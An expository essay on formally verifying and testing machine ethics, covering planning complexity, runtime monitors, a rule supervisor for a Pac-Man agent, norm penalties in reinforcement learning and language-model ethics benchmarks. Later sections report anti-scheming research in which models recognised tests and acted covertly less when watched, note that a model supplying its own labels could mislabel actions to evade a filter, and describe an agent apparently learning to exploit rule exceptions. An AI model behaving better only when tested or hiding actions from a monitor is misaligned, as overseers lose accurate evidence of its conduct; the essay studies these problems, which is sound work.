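Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan causes a harm if leaving out some combination of its actions would have avoided that harm. A plan with 20 actions has about a million such combinations, and one with 50 actions has about a quadrillion. Checking the actions one at a time isn't enough, because different actions may produce the same effect. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a room lit by both a lamp and a candle. The room stays lit without either one, so removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that light isn't needed to see.

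The rescue robot's task resembles the last row of the table. Under that row's principle, no plan is permissible when there are two people and time to save only one, because whichever person the robot saves, another plan would have avoided the harm to the other. Lindner and colleagues find the same for the trolley problem. An attempt to prove that the robot always acts permissibly would fail here, and developers would learn from the failure that no plan can satisfy their principle in this case. Discovering such conflicts in advance can take a lot of computation too. According to *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), deciding whether a planning problem puts an agent's values in conflict is also PSPACE-complete.

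All these results describe the worst case, so they will not hinder a robot that compares four short plans. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes an approach that uses model checking to determine whether plans are permissible. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), a survey of results like these, concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right, but few developers need perfection, and people also make moral decisions with limited time and memory. The results are more useful for deciding which principles a robot has enough time and memory to apply to long plans.

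### Smaller claims, monitors and experiments

Defenders of proof most often respond to these limits by claiming less. Russell and colleagues suggest verifying components separately and combining the guarantees. They also suggest proving that a system acts correctly given the information it has, which avoids modeling the real environment. The work on the Asimov governor follows both suggestions.

Jilk objects that such proofs cover a robot's intentions but leave out the harder problem of what it does. He imagines a component that only outputs whether it chooses a good action or a bad one. Its output is always "good", which is easy to verify, but the rest of the robot determines what happens. He considers the layered designs of Fisher, Dennis and Webster more substantial, but thinks they still leave perception and movement unverified.

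The objection is sound if someone presents the proof as a guarantee about outcomes. It is less damaging to the narrower claim, because a proof that the rescue robot ranked its options correctly would still have led its developers to examine the timing. Jilk accepts that the approach can be useful in narrow, regulated settings, and he mainly objects to claims of certainty about general artificial intelligence.

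Another reply is to check the robot while it runs. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a program that checks each action the agent proposes, given what has happened so far, and replaces any unacceptable action with an acceptable one. Developers could verify this program once and keep it when they changed the rest of the software, as long as the sensor readings and motor commands kept the same meaning. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter that works with any system that always finishes its calculation, but they admit that the main difficulty is defining what the filter should approve.

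These monitors need an acceptable action to fall back on. For a robot that only has to avoid hurting people, standing still is often acceptable. For the rescue robot, standing still scores 10, because the person falls into the hole. The monitor would have to find a rescue by itself, and would then be about as complicated as the software it was supposed to check. When the robot can't save everyone, there may be no acceptable fallback.

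A monitor could instead check the assumptions behind a proof, as Bremner and colleagues suggested for the Asimov governor. In the arena, it could compare each predicted position with the actual one, or count how often the robot changed its target. After two changes within a second, it could make the robot commit to one rescue. But somebody has to anticipate the problem, and the warning has to come early enough for a rescue. At the speed the "people" were moving, one 35 centimetres from the hole would reach it in five seconds.

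The rescuer already had a simple safeguard of this type. Its simulation assumed that the "person" would keep moving in a straight line, which was never quite true, and updates every half-second corrected the error as the two robots got closer. Winfield and colleagues credit these updates with making the interceptions reliable. But the robot could also change its target at each update, which contributed to a different failure.

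Experiments can test a model's assumptions before anyone relies on them. When Dennis and colleagues built the grid, the speeds of all the robots were already known from the trials. A revised model could limit the rescuer to those speeds, move the people steadily towards the hole and include positions from which the robot can reach either of them. If the model was accurate, the search should find runs in which the robot wavers and both people fall. The researchers could then use the model to predict the results for a new starting arrangement and test the prediction on the real robots, much as in the corroborative approach to the handover robot. Dennis and colleagues hoped to connect their program to physical robots for such comparisons, and the Asimov governor later partly achieved this.

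A more accurate model has more states to search, however. The rescuer travelled at most five centimetres between decisions, so a grid that could show its hesitation would need squares of about that size. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, which gives 1,584 squares. Three robots can occupy 15,625 combinations of squares on the original 25-square grid and about four billion on the finer one, counting those in which robots overlap. These figures leave out which way each robot is facing. Developers may have to search a coarse model for situations that nobody thought of, and then run those situations on the real robot to see what the model got wrong.

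## Systems that learn their ethics

Most of the systems discussed so far follow human-written rules that others can read. A system that learns its ethics from examples or rewards may have no such rules for a model checker to check or stakeholders to approve. The strength of the case for proof then depends on where the system stores what it has learned.

GenEth, the program that derives principles from ethicists' verdicts, stores those principles as explicit conditions on scores. A model checker can verify them just as it verifies hand-written rules, because it examines what a rule permits regardless of where the rule came from. Developers only have to repeat the check when the system learns something new, as Dennis and Fisher suggest for systems that adapt to their users.

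Other systems store what they have learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules. Developers can add a separate symbolic program that checks each action, and prove properties of that program. A language model used on its own has no explicit ethical reasoner, so the evidence about its ethics comes almost entirely from scenario tests.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy that determines what it does in each situation. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the arcade game Pac-Man, then imposed rules that it had not learned. Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze where two ghosts also move around. If he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The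 main test made Pac-Man a "vegan" by forbidding him to eat ghosts.

A program called the normative supervisor works between the game and the policy. At every move, it does the following:

1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical statements, and notes which ghosts are scared.
2. It adds rules that connect the general prohibition to particular moves. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north.
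3. A theorem prover derives which moves the rules forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the policy chooses the remaining move with the highest predicted reward.

If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor looks for the move that would break the fewest. The logic allows rules to have exceptions and to outrank one another. The prover took about a thousandth of a second per move on a laptop, so the agent did not have to wait for it.

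The table shows the results for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts. Each row covers 1,000 games.

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Don't eat ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

Banning Pac-Man from eating ghosts removed nearly all the violations without reducing the number of wins. The score fell because he no longer earned points for eating them. The researchers could also change the rules without retraining the agent.

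The last row shows the drawback of keeping the rules separate from the learning. The policy did not include the rule that cells with power pellets were out of bounds, so it kept selecting moves into them. When the supervisor removed such a move, the next-best option was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost ate him. A proof that he obeyed the rules would not have revealed this problem.

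### Forced violations and a missing rule

Neufeld and colleagues used the supervisor's log to find out why the vegan Pac-Man still ate ghosts. They then set out to prove that only two situations leave him without a permitted move: a passage with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. They argue that two ghosts cannot block every way out of a junction with three or more exits. The result concerns only the rules and the maze, so it does not depend on what the policy has learned.

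The argument assumes that one ghost blocks one exit, which is true in narrow passages. In an open area, a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man could move into either of two cells next to him, so it blocks two exits. The other ghost could then block the third exit and make standing still unsafe. The proof does not rule this out, although the log contained only the two expected situations.

Testing also revealed a case the rules had missed. A "vegetarian" Pac-Man, for whom only the blue ghost was forbidden food, ate it once in 100 games without breaking any rule. The two had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared after Pac-Man had committed to the move but before determining who ate whom. The researchers added a rule about approaching such cells when a ghost was near.

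When the researchers trained the agent for longer and ran 1,000 games, the situation never arose, with or without the new rule, as a better player had less reason to get into it. They concluded that a poorly trained agent is useful for testing rules because it gets into situations that a good one avoids.

Neufeld and colleagues also worried that a policy might learn to exploit exceptions. In one variation, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any number of ghosts after his first violation. He broke the rule in 55 games out of 1,000, compared with at most 43 under the plain ban. They suggest that he learned from the extra points to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The difference could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible enough to matter for any system that continues to learn under supervision.

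### Penalties during training

One remedy is to teach the agent the rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the same supervisor during training, and the theorem prover's conclusions determined when the agent was punished. The policy can then take the rules into account when planning, but the agent's behaviour depends on how well it has learned.

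Choosing the rewards is also difficult. Suppose a self-driving car earns a point whenever it satisfies the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the car also earns points when no one is at the crossing. It may learn to delay instead of finishing its journey. The researchers' account, AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), explains that in some scenarios the agent will either ignore the norm or procrastinate, whatever reward they choose, so they switched to punishing violations.

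In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective, rank the norms, and calculate how large the penalties must be. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can earn at most 100 points for collecting resources, can enter a dangerous area at most ten times, and always knows the result of an action. With a penalty of 101 points per entry, the resources never justify going in. If meeting a deadline ranks above avoiding the area, the penalty for missing it must exceed the 1,010 points for ten entries plus the 100 points for resources, so 1,111 is enough.

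In a grid-world test, the agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, which took priority. It crossed one dangerous area because its starting position had no other way out. Later, it took a safe path even though a dangerous one offered more resources.

The researchers prove that an agent that behaves optimally violates the norms as little as possible, with higher-ranked norms taking priority. But developers can rarely show that training has found optimal behaviour, especially when the policy is a neural network. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since adapted the penalties to deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks, but better performance in a complex environment would not by itself prove that the agent's behaviour is optimal.

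Researchers can also check a policy after training. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present one algorithm that model-checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy if it doesn't. They demonstrate both on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural policies. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the task as finding the most useful policy among those that satisfy the norms, but does not yet deal with conflicting norms.

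### Formal Raising

In October 2026, Drechsler and Plump published a proposal in which conflicts are central. It builds on model raising, the idea from Aydin and colleagues that a language model should acquire values along with knowledge from the beginning of its training. Drechsler and Plump would represent some of those values as properties that a program can check, and use the results of those checks to train the model and choose its actions.

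Each property has a priority and may also be a hard constraint. The program compares actions by the number of properties they violate, starting with the highest priority, as the aircraft system ETHAN does:

a ≺ b ⇔ V(a) < V(b) at the highest priority where V(a) ≠ V(b)

Here a ≺ b means that action a is preferable to action b, and V is the number of violations at that priority. In the main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. The first two answers in the table come from the published version, and the third is an addition.

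| Answer | Endangers life (priority 100) | Lies (priority 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No |
| Give a false location | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer, if this keeps the person safe | No | No |

Between the first two answers, the program chooses the lie, because the two differ at priority 100 and telling the truth is worse there. It still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. The ranking allows lies that save lives without a separate exception. Refusing would be better than either answer, but the program can only compare the actions it receives.

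A hard constraint overrides the priorities, so the program rejects an action that violates one whenever an alternative doesn't. Drechsler and Plump's example is non-discrimination, which they set against a minor inconvenience. But the same rule makes the program prefer an action that treats everybody equally and lets somebody die over one that discriminates and saves a life. This may not be what people meant by a hard constraint, and a scenario test would be an easy way to find out.

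If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the case is undecided. Like ETHAN, it ignores how many people are in danger. Drechsler and Plump value undecided cases because they show a teacher where the model needs more examples or another property. They also suggest using the program's verdicts as training examples, as part of the training objective, or to filter out bad actions before the model acts.

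This is still a plan, and Drechsler and Plump do not report using their software, a small demonstrator written in C, to train a model. In the printed version, six yes-or-no facts describe an action, so there are only 64 descriptions and 4,096 ordered pairs to check. Proving that the program ranks every pair correctly would be easy, but a language model trained on its verdicts could still behave differently. Drechsler and Plump accept that verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques.

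A correct proof about the ranking does not protect against a wrong label. Suppose an assistant could either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and leave the decision to her. If another component wrongly labels the pressure "not manipulative" and records no violation of her autonomy, the two actions tie. The program reports an undecided case, and if the developer breaks ties by how often users follow the advice, the assistant may well choose the pressure. If presenting the facts also involved disclosing something private, the program would rank the pressure higher without any tie-breaking.

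### Scoring a language model's reasons

A tester can still present scenarios to a language model that has no symbolic component and assess its reasoning. Moor similarly preferred judging a robot's justifications to comparing its decisions with people's. *MOREBENCH* (2025) assesses reasoning in 1,000 scenarios in which a model either advises somebody or acts by itself. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for good reasoning.

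An expert might require the reasoning to mention a patient's interests, weigh them against a relative's, or avoid recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. To check for bias, the developers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria did not seem to favour either one.

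The reasoning of 14 models satisfied, on average, 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically. These averages match the individual results in the paper, though its text gives 77.5 and 41.5 per cent. Models' scores on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning did not predict how well they met the criteria. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

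A model can score low because it reasoned briefly rather than badly. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they write out more steps and so satisfy more criteria. Another language model marks the reasoning, and its verdicts match experts' only imperfectly. When developers keep a model's full reasoning private, the grader usually sees only a summary. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model sets out moral considerations. That skill is useful in an adviser, but the score doesn't establish how the model reached its decision.

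### Same verdict, different grounds

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and models that agree on a verdict also agree on the reasons. They selected 500 short items from an existing ethics benchmark, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. Seven models did the same task. The three most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items.

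For some items, people and models also chose reasons from a list. The next table shows how closely they agreed. In the rows about principles, which allowed more than one answer, the score is the number of choices made by both divided by the number made by either. In the other rows, it is the proportion of matching answers.

| What they had to choose | Two people | Two of the top models | A person and any model |
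|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind judgements of excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason why treatment is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People and models agreed much less about reasons than about verdicts, but the same was true between people. On everyday wrongs, the overlap in reasons between people and models was 0.350, not far below the 0.420 between two people. The last column also includes weaker models, which may have lowered its figures.

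The better evidence is that people and models consistently judged excuses differently. People most often said the excuse was irrelevant to the duty (38 per cent), while the top models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. In one item, a driver says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people thought the theft irrelevant to the toll, while all the models marked the case as morally wrong.

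A tester could check whether this matters by changing "stole" to "borrowed". The new excuse is just as irrelevant, so people should still reject it, but a model that rejected the original only because of the theft might accept it. This test would be useful because, as Machidon and colleagues caution, the reason a model generates may not be what produced its verdict. Their five annotators had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so other people might give different reasons.

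### Conflicts between written principles

Some developers write a specification, or constitution, for how their language models should behave. It resembles the ethical rules of a symbolic system, except that no reasoner applies it step by step. Suppose a specification requires a model to respect users' choices and protect their health, and a user asks for help with a ten-day fast. One model may supply a plan and another may refuse, and each response would follow one of the principles. The fault is then in the specification, which gives no guidance for when the two conflict.

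*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses disagreements between models to find gaps in their specifications. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that require a choice between values and gave them to 12 leading models. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed strongly. The researchers also found principles that contradicted one another, passages open to several interpretations, and guidance too general to distinguish a good response from a poor one. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), these problems appeared even among models trained on the same specification.

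This method can find suspicious scenarios without an agreed answer, so it is practical on a scale that no panel of ethicists could manage. People still have to decide how to repair the specification. The method is less likely to find mistakes that all the models share. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that their priorities were broadly similar. On one list of everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for every model. If the models are wrong about privacy, comparing them may not reveal it.

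Dong and colleagues also found that a model can favour different values when it answers a multiple-choice question and when it carries out the same task with software tools. They therefore recorded what models did in 4,335 tasks across 394 simulated working environments. The software that connected a model to its tools also affected its priorities, so a result for the model alone may not apply to the finished product.

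### When a model recognises a test

The supervised Pac-Man agent receives only facts about the game, so it cannot represent whether somebody is testing it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and may detect that a scenario looks artificial. If it behaves better as a result, the test overstates how well it will behave in use.

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to consider written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more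 likely. The researchers could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

This also undermines the statistical argument for testing. The bound of about 3/n on the failure rate assumes that a system behaves in test scenarios as it would in the same situations in use. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but fails in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. It will fail only 0.1 per cent of the tests, a tenth of its failure rate in use. Running more tests would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of the 0.1 per cent rate more precise.

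More natural scenarios should make tests harder for a model to detect. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the task description never mentions the conflict between values, and the model encounters it only while doing the task. The model could still notice that the environment is simulated. A symbolic filter that checks every action has an advantage because it applies the same rules whether or not the model suspects a test. But the filter relies on correct labels, and if the model supplies them, it could mislabel its actions to hide something.

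### Ethics that nobody specified in advance

A workshop on machine ethics at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026 considered a more basic objection to written rules. The *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* questions whether people can specify every ethical requirement in advance as AI systems become more capable and their interactions more complex. Emergent machine ethics studies how standards of behaviour might arise from interactions among AI systems and people. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, by Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, summarises a related argument from an invited talk by Mizuki Oka, that current methods impose fixed ethics from one side and can't accommodate values that differ and change.

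The objection applies to anyone who claims that a list of properties is complete. Even in a game with two ghosts and five possible moves, the researchers overlooked the case of the ghost at the power pellet. But people who favour formal methods don't need a complete list. They can specify a few things that must always or never happen, add to them when a test reveals a gap, and check each new version. Drechsler and Plump propose keeping versions of the specification so that people can see what changed, and their program reports cases that the current version does not settle.

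The two camps partly agree. Dennis and Fisher helped to organise the workshop and co-wrote its preface, which calls for formal verification and emergent approaches "working in tandem". In the other invited talk, Elizaveta Tennant proposed combining learning with formal constraints, because a system that only learns may imitate moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake.

An emergent standard also needs checking, because it may suit the machines but not people. Delivery robots, for example, might learn to get through crowded streets quickly by never slowing down, because pedestrians step aside. Although nobody would have specified that convention, a developer could specify in advance that a robot must never force a person into the road, and check the robots' behaviour against that rule.
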